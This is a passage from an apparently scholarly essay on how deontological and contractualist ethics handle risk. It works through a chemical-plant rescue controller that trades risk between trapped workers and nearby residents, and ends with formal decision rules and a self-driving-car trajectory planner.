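The remaining answer is to set a limit on the chance of harm somewhere in between, such as 1%. A large enough benefit can justify the act only if the chance is below the limit. Any limit will seem arbitrary, because it is hard to give a reason for 1% that doesn't support 2% equally well. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more damaging objection.

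In one example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting. Your moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person who threatens others by accident, and you do not know whether either skier is acting deliberately. Suppose the theory sets the limit at a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 11.6%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

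Judging each shot separately doesn't help, because the verdict would then depend on the number of bullets, and it is very hard to believe that this number matters. If the skiers were lined up so that a single bullet would stop both, that shot would exceed the limit, but neither of two bullets fired one after the other would.

The same thing happens at the plant with a limit of 1%. Acting now in one fire carries a 0.5% chance of a release, and acting in two independent fires carries a combined chance of just under 1%, so both are allowed. Acting in three carries a 1.49% chance, which is over the limit. If the fires are at three plants, three separate controllers may each act, but a central computer may not send one command that makes all three plants act. The rescue of fifteen workers would then depend on whether the plants were controlled separately or centrally.

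A defender might apply the limit to everything an agent does over time. Huemer applies this idea to criminal justice. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the permitted limit. After millions of trials, it will still almost certainly have exceeded the limit. If each jury must also count the risks taken by other juries, the standard of proof has to rise with every conviction. If jurors count only their own past verdicts, two members of the same jury may need different standards. Similarly, a controller that had already acted in two fires would not be allowed to rescue the workers in a third, while a newly installed controller next door could rescue them.

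### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the probability limit can be defended if it is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit then applies to the risk each person faces, not to the chance that someone dies. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6% chance of being wrongly killed. The central computer may send its command to three plants, because no resident of any town faces more than a 0.5% risk.

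This answers the original example and explains why the wiring is irrelevant. It works less well when the same people face the danger repeatedly. Three fires at one plant expose the same residents to a 1.49% chance of death in total, so each rescue is permissible alone but the three together are not. Huemer accepts that such cases are less common and regards the reply as some progress.

His stronger objection concerns a soldier who has three ways to end a war, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 people inside are innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids only the first option. If the soldier had to choose between shooting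 the one person and destroying a city, the limit would require him to destroy the city.

A similar case could arise at the plant. Suppose 1,000 workers are trapped and the limit on each resident's risk of death is 1%. One rescue has a 1.1% chance of killing a single resident. Another is certain to release gas over one of 200 districts, each with 200 people, and the wind will determine which. The second rescue is certain to kill 200 people, but it gives each resident only a 0.5% chance of death, so it is the only one within the limit. A limit on individual risk may be a useful part of a rule, but it cannot be the only protection for bystanders.

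### Weighing the duty by its probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. On his view, if the reason not to kill someone has a finite weight W when the killing is certain, it has weight p × W when the chance of killing them is p. Lazar treats probability similarly, arguing that deontologists can discount a moral reason in proportion to its probability and still hold that harming is worse than failing to help.

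Part of Lazar's case is that the alternatives are worse. A cut-off for small probabilities makes the verdict depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities, as in Barrington's objection. Lazar also argues against the view that killing cannot be compared with other losses at all. He imagines saving a national park with an explosion that might kill someone. If we could compare a 1% chance of the death with losing the park, we could raise the chance step by step until the two were roughly equal, and would then know how a certain death compares. So if a certain killing is incomparable, even the tiniest chance of one must be too. Since almost any act carries such a chance, we could never rationally choose anything.

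Discounting removes the puzzle about repeated acts. Suppose a bystander killed counts 1.5 times as much as a worker not saved. For one fire, the weighted total is 1.75 for A and 2.0 for waiting, so A is better. For three fires, the totals are 5.25 and 6.0, so A is still better, whether the controller sends one command or three.

A strict absolutist would say this gives up the main point, because enough trapped workers could now justify even a release that is certain. Lazar also rejects the usual expected utility requirement that people always choose the option with the highest total, since morality often permits them to do less than the best for others. A deontologist could therefore accept these sums and still hold that the controller may wait when A has a slightly higher total.

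The weight of a duty not to harm may depend on how likely the harm is. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, compares two cases in which a demolition worker destroys a building and kills a man trapped inside. In the first, she thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is inside. In the second, she hears a voice that might be a television and puts the chance at 80%. Most philosophers would say that she is more to blame in the second case. Lazar thinks the killing is also a graver wrong, because it shows greater disrespect for the victim and leaves his safety more dependent on luck.

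He measures the disrespect by what the demolition worker's choice implies about the value of a life. Going ahead at an 80% risk of death treats avoiding the death as worth at most 1.25 times the commercial gain, and going ahead at a 1% risk treats it as worth at most 100 times the gain. By the same reasoning, a designer who has the controller act immediately treats avoiding a resident's death as worth at most 1.75 times as much as saving a worker. This choice is much less insulting than the demolition worker's because there are lives on both sides.

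This view would make a 0.5% risk of a release easier to justify than it first appears, but it brings back some of the earlier difficulty. If the same residents face three fires, the weight given to the wrong of killing them could change depending on whether we use the 0.5% chance in each fire or the 1.49% chance overall. Standard expected utility theory also cannot account for such an effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because it assigns each outcome a value that does not depend on how likely the outcome was.

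### Attempts to keep the prohibition absolute

Some philosophers still think Huemer gives up too soon. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, accepts that the objection defeats any theory that judges an act by its own chances alone. He proves that no such theory can simultaneously give a verdict on every act, forbid some risks absolutely, permit others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. But he distinguishes these theories from ones that compare an act with its alternatives, which might absolutely forbid any act that is more wrongful than it needs to be without setting a fixed limit on risk.

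This is a gap in Huemer's argument, but at the plant the rule's choice would depend on what counts as wrongful. If only killing does, the rule selects the option least likely to kill anyone, even if the difference is one in a billion and hundreds of workers are trapped. If abandoning the workers is also wrongful, somebody has to decide how that compares with exposing the residents, which is the question the weight was meant to answer.

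Another approach keeps ordinary expected utility but caps the value of any rescue. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities of this general kind, such as saving a life over preventing any number of mild headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical model for killing. The value of saving lives approaches a ceiling of 100 as more people are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. A certain killing is then never permissible, but a risk below 10% can be if the rescue saves enough people. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, explain why a theory might need such a ceiling. If a life mattered infinitely more than a minor ailment, preventing any number of ailments could never justify even a tiny risk to a life, and they call this untenable.

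The model gives opposite answers for the plant depending on how it counts violations. If each resident's death counts separately, a release has a value of −200,000 and the highest permissible chance is 0.05%, so Option A would be forbidden no matter how many workers were trapped. If a release counts as one violation, a 0.5% chance of it subtracts only 5 units, which a large rescue could easily outweigh. The second method seems indefensible because it treats killing 200 people as no worse than killing one. The ceiling also makes saving a million people hardly better than saving half a million, which is the timidity discussed earlier.

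Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen. A release that requires both a stuck valve and a failed scrubber would need a special explanation, whereas a release that happens whenever the wind blows from the west would not. On this view risks do not add up, because having three fires does not make the least abnormal way a release could happen any more normal. That avoids Jackson and Smith's paradox, but it makes the view hard to apply to a widely sold machine. Over 1,000 fires, the chance of at least one release is over 99%, and a designer can hardly ignore that just because each release would be abnormal.

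### When enough is at stake

*Threshold deontologists* think that a moral constraint holds until enough is at stake and then gives way. They might refuse to kill one person to save five but be willing to kill one to save a thousand. The simplest way to extend this view to risk is to turn the threshold into a weight. If killing one person is permissible only to save at least 1,000, each killing counts 1,000 times as much as a failure to save one person.

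The table shows how strict such a rule is at the plant. The first two columns of results assume five trapped workers. The last column gives the number of trapped workers needed to satisfy the rule when the chance of a release is 0.5% and each worker has the same chances as before.

| Weight of a bystander killed | A beats waiting if the chance of a release is below | C beats waiting if the chance of a release is below | Workers needed for A to beat waiting |
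|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 229 | 1 in 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,140 | 1 in 160 | 29 |
| 100 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 1,600 | 286 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 2,858 |

With a weight of 1,000, the controller could act now only if the engineers showed that a release is about 570 times less likely than they believe. They could not show this with any realistic testing programme, so the constraint would be absolute in practice, though not in theory.

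Other threshold deontologists treat the constraint as a switch instead of a weight. It has full force when fewer than 1,000 lives are at stake and none when 1,000 or more are. If the controller's waiting creates a 1% chance that the fire will reach a tank farm and kill 1,000 people, this rule doesn't settle whether 1,000 lives are at stake. The theory needs a second threshold for how likely the greater disaster has to be, and this is open to the same objections as the first. Treating the constraint as a weight avoids the problem. The possible disaster adds 10 expected deaths to waiting, so A's break-even value rises from 1.75 to 11.75.

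Choosing a weight does not settle how the engineers should treat deaths that have already happened. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar (2018) considers someone who judged a goal worth a certain amount of harm and has since caused that much without achieving it. Achieving it now would require further harm that would have been acceptable on its own. Similarly, a regulator might approve the controller on the understanding that the whole programme is worth at most 200 bystanders' lives. If an early release kills 200, the regulator must decide whether to switch off the remaining controllers, even if they can still be expected to save more people than they kill. A rule that considers only future outcomes would keep them running, whereas a limit on the programme's total bystander deaths would shut them down. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) treats such past harm as one of several problems for a simple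 expected-value approach to repeated decisions.

### Two German statements of the constraint

Germany has produced two well-known public statements of the duty not to sacrifice bystanders. In June 2017 an ethics commission set up by the federal transport minister published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. The rule on unavoidable accidents forbids programmers to distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex, or to offset victims against one another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also says that people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

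The rule is only a recommendation, and it covers only vehicles. It applies most clearly to a car that could save its passengers by driving into someone on the pavement. The commission still accepted some risk to uninvolved people, since it held that unavoidable residual risks do not rule out automated driving if the overall balance of risks is positive, and automated cars will certainly kill some pedestrians. The rule therefore depends on a difference between sacrificing people and exposing them to a risk, but the commission gave no probability at which exposure becomes sacrifice. By analogy, the rule would forbid deliberately directing the gas over the streets to save the workers, but it is much less clear whether it would forbid taking a 0.5% chance of an accidental release.

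The other statement is a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court of 15 February 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany had passed a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against people's lives, if nothing else could stop it. The Court struck this provision down, holding that the constitution gave the federal parliament no power to authorise such a use of the armed forces. It also held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. The Court rejected the argument that killing them was permissible because they were going to die anyway.

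The second reason did not apply to an aircraft carrying only the attackers, or nobody. Where it did apply, the judgment is stricter than the doctrine of double effect. Nobody needs the passengers to die, so on the usual test their deaths are a side effect, but the Court still ruled out killing them.

The judgment concerned a state that would knowingly kill identifiable people. The uncertainty was mostly about the threat, since officials might have to act on a mere suspicion that the aircraft was a weapon, while a missile would almost certainly kill everyone on board. At the plant, the danger to the workers is fairly well known, and option A is unlikely to kill bystanders. An engineer who cited the judgment against option A would be extending it to a kind of case the Court did not decide.

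### Whether the duty binds the machine or its designers

Lazar warns that unless somebody develops a deontological theory of decisions under risk, all future AI agents will be consequentialists. Building such a theory into a machine would not give it duties. The controller cannot understand that the residents have rights or care about respecting them. If violating a right requires breaching a duty, a controller that gases a street has violated nobody's rights. That seems wrong, because somebody would owe the residents an explanation and compensation, which nobody owes the victims of a landslide.

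Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would avoid this result. Her critics reply that moral constraints cannot apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger. At the plant, it is simpler to assign the duties to the people who wrote the rule and installed the controller. This works less well for a machine that learned its behaviour, if its designers could not have predicted what it would do.

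It also matters why killing is worse than failing to save. If killing is worse because of the attitude it shows in the killer, such as contempt or indifference, that reason may not apply to a machine, which has no attitude towards its victims. People could then make a wrongful act permissible by handing it over to a machine. That result is absurd, which is a reason to base the duty on the residents' claims instead. Lazar's argument from security can provide that basis. If a controller will expose people to gas whenever the chance of killing them is low enough, their safety depends partly on luck, whatever attitudes the machine or its designers have.

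A designer's duties can also be stricter than those of a person on the spot. A foreman who acts in panic to save five friends may have an excuse if the gas escapes. The designers have no such excuse, because they had months to think and no friends in danger. Keeling argues that a requirement to kill would be too demanding, but this argument is weaker for a machine, because the controller will not suffer from killing as a person can. If option A is permissible, sparing the controller is therefore no reason to make it optional, although the designers may still be distressed by what their program did.

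The line between doing and allowing is also less clear for designers than for a person who waits beside a fire, because programming a controller to wait is itself an act. Whether the designers have harmed the workers seems to depend on what the controller replaced. If there was no rescue system before, the workers have lost nothing. If the controller replaced a foreman who would have opened the valve, the designers have removed a protection the workers relied on, which is closer to harming them. This weakens the case for giving the residents extra weight.

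Judging each fire separately may be a natural way for a foreman to avoid Jackson and Smith's paradox, but it is much less so for a designer, whose one decision covers every fire. If the designer judges all the fires together, a 1% limit on the chance of ever killing a bystander would forbid almost any widely used machine that can kill, including an ordinary car. Aboodi and colleagues' version of the limit is more workable here, because most residents live near one plant and will face few fires.

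## Justifying the risk to each person exposed

Aboodi and colleagues base their limit on what each person can object to, but somebody still has to choose the limit. A theory called *contractualism* compares people's objections directly. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is permissible if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and their objections, or *complaints*, are compared one against one, so many small complaints never add up to a large one.

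In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is nearly as strong as his, so the station must free him, however many people are watching.

### Comparing each person's chances

*Ex ante contractualism*, which the philosopher Johann Frick developed, measures complaints by people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. These are the chances of death at the plant, assuming that the 20 deaths in a release after a warning could fall on any of the 200 residents:

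| Option | Each worker | Each resident |
|---|---|---|
| A: act now | 5% | 0.5% |
| B: wait | 40% | none |
| C: warn, then act | 15% | 0.05% |

Waiting instead of acting now lowers each worker's chance of survival by 35 percentage points, while acting lowers each resident's by half a point. The worker's complaint is 70 times as strong, so the controller should act. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would have to count it as 70 times worse to make the two complaints equal.

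Option C does badly on this view, although it has the fewest expected deaths. Warning first raises each worker's risk by 10 points and lowers each resident's by only 0.45, so A also beats C. The residents could still insist that the controller sound the siren at the moment it acts, since this adds nothing to the workers' risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, reports Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reject a risky practice if a lower risk would bring a similar benefit.

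The number of residents doesn't affect this reasoning. If 20,000 people lived near the plant and a release would kill them all, acting now would lead to about 100 expected deaths instead of 1.25, but each resident's complaint would be just as weak. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Ex ante contractualism gives priority to those most at risk, who at the plant are the workers.

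### Frick's argument and its limits

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

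Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. Suppose we were choosing for one child, Ann, and life with a paralysed leg were worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The second vaccine would be worth 9.99 to her on average, so we should choose it. The same holds for every other child, and afterwards we could tell each family that we had done what was best for their child. We could not say this to the 1,000 named children who would die under the third vaccine.

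This argument doesn't apply to the plant, because it works only when one option is better for everybody, and each resident would be safer if the controller waited. Frick uses a second example for this kind of conflict. A mining company can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise certainly die, or make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each person's risk of death from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because his complaint is far stronger than a complaint about two percentage points of risk.

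Rüger has two replies. First, the chance that at least two miners will die because the company skipped the safety work is only about 60%, so someone who judges by outcomes need not treat those deaths as certain and might also rescue the trapped miner. Second, small risks differ from small harms. However many people have headaches, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache, but the more miners are at risk, the more likely it is that one of them will die. The same is true of the residents, so it would be a mistake to treat their half-point risks like fifteen minutes of missed football.

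Frick accepts that the number of people at risk matters once it is large enough. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and he thinks that at some number like this the company should let the trapped miner die. He would justify this with a separate principle about overall well-being. Rüger calls the move ad hoc and points out that Frick's opponents can make it too. The engineers could not use contractualism to find the point, somewhere between 200 and 20,000 residents, at which the extra principle would have to take over.

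### Victims whom nobody has identified

Suppose the rescue always vents a trace of gas that is certain to kill one resident with a rare lung condition and harms no one else. This replaces the 0.5% chance of a release, so the expected deaths stay at 1.25. If the company knows who this resident is, her complaint against acting is 100 points, and the controller must wait. If the company knows only that one of the 200 residents has the condition, each of them faces a 0.5% chance of death, and the controller should act, even though the rescue would kill the same woman in both cases.

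In Rüger's version, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving the people in them slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. On the scale used for Ann, with disfigurement at 9.5, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. Ex ante contractualism then requires you to let him kill. Rüger objects that this sacrifices one life to spare many people minor harms, which contractualism was meant to rule out.

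Frick accepts ignorance as a defence when identifying the victims would be very expensive. The company could not use that defence if a cheap blood test could identify the resident with the lung condition, and it ought to offer the test. But if no such test exists, the objection still applies.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, answers it by giving a full complaint to anyone whose fate is already settled, even if nobody can name that person. The controller would then have to wait even if the company had not identified the resident. If a truly random process chose the victim at the last moment, everyone would have only the weak complaint. This seems right for the lung condition, but it is harder to apply to the original release, where the engineers don't know whether there will be a victim.

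### Judging by the deaths themselves

Under *ex post contractualism*, people have the complaints they would have once the harm had happened. A resident killed by the gas therefore has as strong a complaint as a dying worker. Scanlon originally reasoned this way but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

The usual objection is that the view would forbid too much. Parts occasionally fall from aircraft, so over the years air travel will almost certainly injure somebody on the ground who never flies. On this view, that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's complaint about losing the chance to travel. At the plant, lives are at stake on both sides, and the verdict depends on how the view treats a death that will probably not happen.

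Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, adopts the strictest reading, on which a possible death counts in full however improbable it is. Under every option, someone then has as strong a complaint as if they were certain to die. If the number of people at risk breaks the tie, 200 possible deaths outweigh five, and the controller should wait.

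Endörfer gives full weight only to foreseeable harm, which he defines in two ways. On the first definition, each of n people faces roughly a 1 in n chance of the harm. On the second, it is nearly certain that at least one of them will suffer it. The two definitions give similar results for aircraft parts, which hit people one at a time, but different results at the plant, where each of the 200 residents faces exactly a 1 in 200 chance of death and the chance that any resident dies is only 0.5%. If the deaths count as foreseeable, Endörfer can apply his argument for letting ambulances break traffic rules, which is that when people will die either way, we should choose the rule under which fewer are expected to die. That favours option C. For the designer of a widely sold controller, the deaths are foreseeable on either definition, because both kinds of death are almost certain over 1,000 fires.

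Steuwer develops another version of the ex post view for its defenders. It treats "the worst-off person" as a single complainant, whoever that turns out to be, and discounts the complaint by the chance that this person is unharmed. The worst-off person dies whenever anyone does, which happens in 5.5% of cases if the controller acts now, 15.5% if it warns first and 40% if it waits. Acting now is therefore best on this version.

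An ex post contractualist could therefore defend any of the three options. Steuwer's version also gives complaints to the second worst-off person, the third, and so on. With option A, five of these people have a 5.5% chance of death and another 195 have a 0.5% chance. These chances add up to 1.25, which is the expected number of deaths. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary risky conduct. The plant case gives her argument some support.

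Zameska adds a complication about people who may not exist. Given a choice between firing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at someone and destroying a box with a 1 in 6 chance of containing somebody, Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe a justification to actual people and the box may hold none. On this view, the workers' case would be stronger if the streets might turn out to be empty. But the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if it might hold a hundred people. Zameska grants that this looks implausible and attributes it to the general contractualist rule against adding up complaints, but that explanation offers little reassurance to anyone setting a rule for a chemical plant.

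### Deaths that come together

Ex ante contractualism does not distinguish between a risk that the residents would die together and a risk that they would die separately. In one of Steuwer's cases, a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. In another, a separate gun points at each of them, with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. Everyone's risk is the same in both cases, but with the guns there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do.

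Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the gas and an independent 0.5% risk to each resident are equally bad. An ex ante contractualist would agree, because nobody can complain on her own behalf that 199 other people would die with her.

The difference does matter under Steuwer's ex post version. With independent hazards, the chance that acting now kills at least one person rises from 5.5% to about 65%. The worst-off person would then be safer if the controller waited, so the verdict changes. Judged by the strongest individual complaint, a rare disaster that kills everyone at once is better than scattered single deaths. Anyone who fears catastrophe will think this ranking is backwards. A contractualist might reply that survivors who lose all their neighbours also have a complaint, but it would be weaker than that of someone who died, so it couldn't change the ranking.

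### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that respecting such a right without exceptions would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, so we have to qualify it. Hansson permits exposure only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive.

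Aaron James argues that people accept the danger from speeding ambulances because each of them has a good chance of needing one. Similar reasoning might apply at the plant, where acting now lowers a trapped person's risk by 35 percentage points and raises a bystander's by half a point. A person gains from a rule of acting now if she is trapped more than once for every 70 times she is exposed as a bystander. Each fire traps five people and exposes 200, a ratio of 1 to 40, so everyone in the area would gain if they took turns working at the plant.

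Taking turns would also change which option is best. For someone equally likely to be any of the 205 people, the chance of death is about 0.6% if the controller acts now, 1.0% if it waits and 0.4% if it warns first. Ex ante contractualism therefore favours warning first (C) before anyone knows who will be trapped, but acting now (A) once the fire has started. Since the engineers write the rule before the fire, the earlier comparison seems better for them to use, but only for people who really might end up in either position.

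Many people who live near the plant, such as a retired woman who has never worked there, gain nothing from the rescue but bear the same risk as their neighbours. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that self-driving cars should spread risk fairly. He thinks that minimising total harm on the road will tend to equalise people's risks, because nobody can predict who will be where in a crash. He notes an exception for people who always travel a road in one direction. The retired woman is permanently in a similar position, which makes her worse off than most road users. Berkey also suggests that pedestrians should bear less of the risk than people in cars, since walking endangers hardly anybody. The same could be said for someone who merely lives beside a plant.

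The company might answer that she benefits from the chemical industry as a whole, perhaps through medicines or clean water. If the relevant system is that broad, almost any plant will satisfy Hansson's condition. But she would get the medicines whether the controller acted or waited, so they can't justify exposing her to the extra danger of acting. The justification has to be a benefit she gets from the rule itself.

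The most direct benefit to each resident would be a reduction in some other risk she faces. If the plant has a serious fire once in 50 years, a rule of always acting adds 1 in 10,000 to her annual risk of death. The company could pay for a faster local ambulance service or make a dangerous junction safer, if this lowered her own risk by at least as much. With a warning, her added risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, so a much smaller improvement would be enough.

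### Payment, notice and consent

Money is a less direct benefit, and it matters whether people are paid before or after an injury. Endörfer imagines an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to a piece of falling aircraft. Everyone under the flight path had a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person injured, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. The two schemes are worth the same on average, so ex ante contractualism gives Jeb no reason to reject the advance payment. If that payment rose to a dollar, the theory would favor it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid a dollar for the risk.

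Defenders of the ex ante view could say that we have a separate duty to help people like Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency treatment, the result is still callous. If it is generous enough to compensate him for his loss, ex post contractualism would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. Appealing to people's fear of going uncompensated doesn't save the ex ante view either, because a slightly larger advance payment could offset that fear.

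Endörfer's objection seems right for residents who survive a release with damaged lungs. For those who die, no later payment can restore what they have lost, and only an advance payment would reach them. Their families should still receive something, and the company has to arrange this beforehand. At $2 million per death, a release would cost $400 million, which might bankrupt the company. But the average cost per fire is only $2 million, so an insurer or a fund shared between many plants could cover the payments.

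Payment can't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer points out that nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's leg, even with full compensation guaranteed. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) treats compensation as one condition among several. The benefits must outweigh the burdens, whoever receives the benefits, and those in charge should look for volunteers or offer extra pay on fair terms, and take special care to keep the risk low. On the engineers' figures, the benefits of acting now outweigh the burdens. The company can offer extra pay to workers who accept the danger, but the residents have not volunteered, and the plant has no siren, so their risk is hardly as low as it could be.

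Prior notice would at least let residents protect themselves or press for changes. It should include the engineers' doubts as well as their best estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Allowing for a faulty model raised the chance of a release from 0.5% to 0.89%, so for a resident who trusts the engineers' figures, nearly half the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

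Consent by a whole community is harder to interpret. A town could vote to accept the controller in return for a siren and an insurance fund, but if the right belongs to each person, as Hansson thinks, a majority can't give it up for the rest. A vote could still improve the terms, especially if the company had to satisfy residents who get nothing from the plant. Meetings before the vote might also reveal which residents can't hear a siren or need help to leave home.

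The company could have warned people and arranged compensation while it was writing the rule, so the lack of time in an emergency excuses the controller but not the company. If it did neither, the residents have a serious complaint against it. On Hansson's view, the controller should then apparently wait, because nothing has overridden the residents' right. But waiting would lower each of the five workers' chances of survival by 35 percentage points because of the company's neglect. It seems fairer to hold the company to account before the fire, by refusing to let it switch the controller on until the warnings and compensation are in place.

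## Writing the rule into a machine

Once the company has decided how much to protect the residents, its engineers must write that decision into a program that can compare options in seconds. The program needs an exact formula, and two formulas that both seem to reflect concern for bystanders can lead to different choices.

### Three forms a rule can take

A *weighted sum* multiplies the expected harm to each group by a weight and adds the results. If W(a) is the expected number of deaths among the workers and S(a) the expected number among the bystanders, the controller selects the option with the lowest value of

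J(a) = W(a) + w · S(a).

As before, w is the weight of a bystander's death compared with a worker's. Option A (act now) has the lowest total if w is below about 0.56, C (warn, then act) if w is between about 0.56 and 12.5, and B (wait) if w is higher. Under this form, enough of any harm can outweigh any other.

A *chance constraint* puts a limit, ε, on the probability of a stated bad event. The controller rejects every option that exceeds the limit and takes the best of the rest:

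minimise EH(a), subject to P(at least one bystander dies | a) ≤ ε.

With a limit of 1%, all three options pass, and the controller chooses C, which has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.85. With a limit of 0.1%, A and C both fail, because each carries a 0.5% chance of a release. The controller therefore waits, which raises the expected deaths to 2.00. The siren doesn't help, because it cuts the deaths in a release from 200 to 20, and the limit concerns only whether anybody dies. Lowering the limit only slightly, from 0.51% to 0.49%, more than doubles the expected deaths.

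The engineers could keep the 0.1% limit but apply it to a different event. If it applies to each resident's chance of death, C passes with 0.05% and A fails with 0.5%. C also passes if the limit applies to the chance that more than 50 bystanders die.

A *strict order of priorities* compares options on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If f₁ is the first measure and f₂ the second, option a beats option b when

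f₁(a) < f₁(b), or f₁(a) = f₁(b) and f₂(a) < f₂(b).

If the controller puts the bystanders' safety first, it waits, however small the chance of a release, but if it puts the workers' safety first, it acts now, however many people live nearby. It doesn't choose C under either order, although C has the fewest expected deaths. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner of this kind for cars, which ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order.

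| Form | Setting | Option selected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A bystander's death counts the same as a worker's | C |
| Weighted sum | A bystander's death counts 20 times as much | B |
| Chance constraint | At most a 1% chance that any bystander dies | C |
| Chance constraint | At most a 0.1% chance that any bystander dies | B |
| Chance constraint | At most a 0.1% chance of death for each resident | C |
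| Strict order | Bystanders first, then workers | B |
| Strict order | Workers first, then bystanders | A |

The probabilities and deaths are the same in every row. An instruction such as "protect bystanders" would fit at least five of the seven rows, so whoever approves the controller needs to see the formula.

### How one planner for self-driving cars works

Real planners often mix these forms. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses all three in one program. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving towards the truck puts the car's passengers in more danger. Any position in the lane divides the risk between them, even if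 nobody meant the software to do so.

The planner first generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. The planner uses this spread and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment.

It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt. For a collision between road users A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, it first calculates

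Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

This is roughly the sudden change of speed that A undergoes. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, Δv is about 34 km/h for the pedestrian and less than 2 km/h for the car. The planner converts Δv into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that H follows the probability of serious injury. They deliberately left out age and sex and did not rank death above lifelong disability.

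The risk to a person at any moment is p × H. The planner takes the highest value along the trajectory as that person's risk, R, rather than the sum, because successive moments are not independent. This is simple to compute, but a trajectory that endangers a cyclist for five seconds can score the same as one that does so for an instant.

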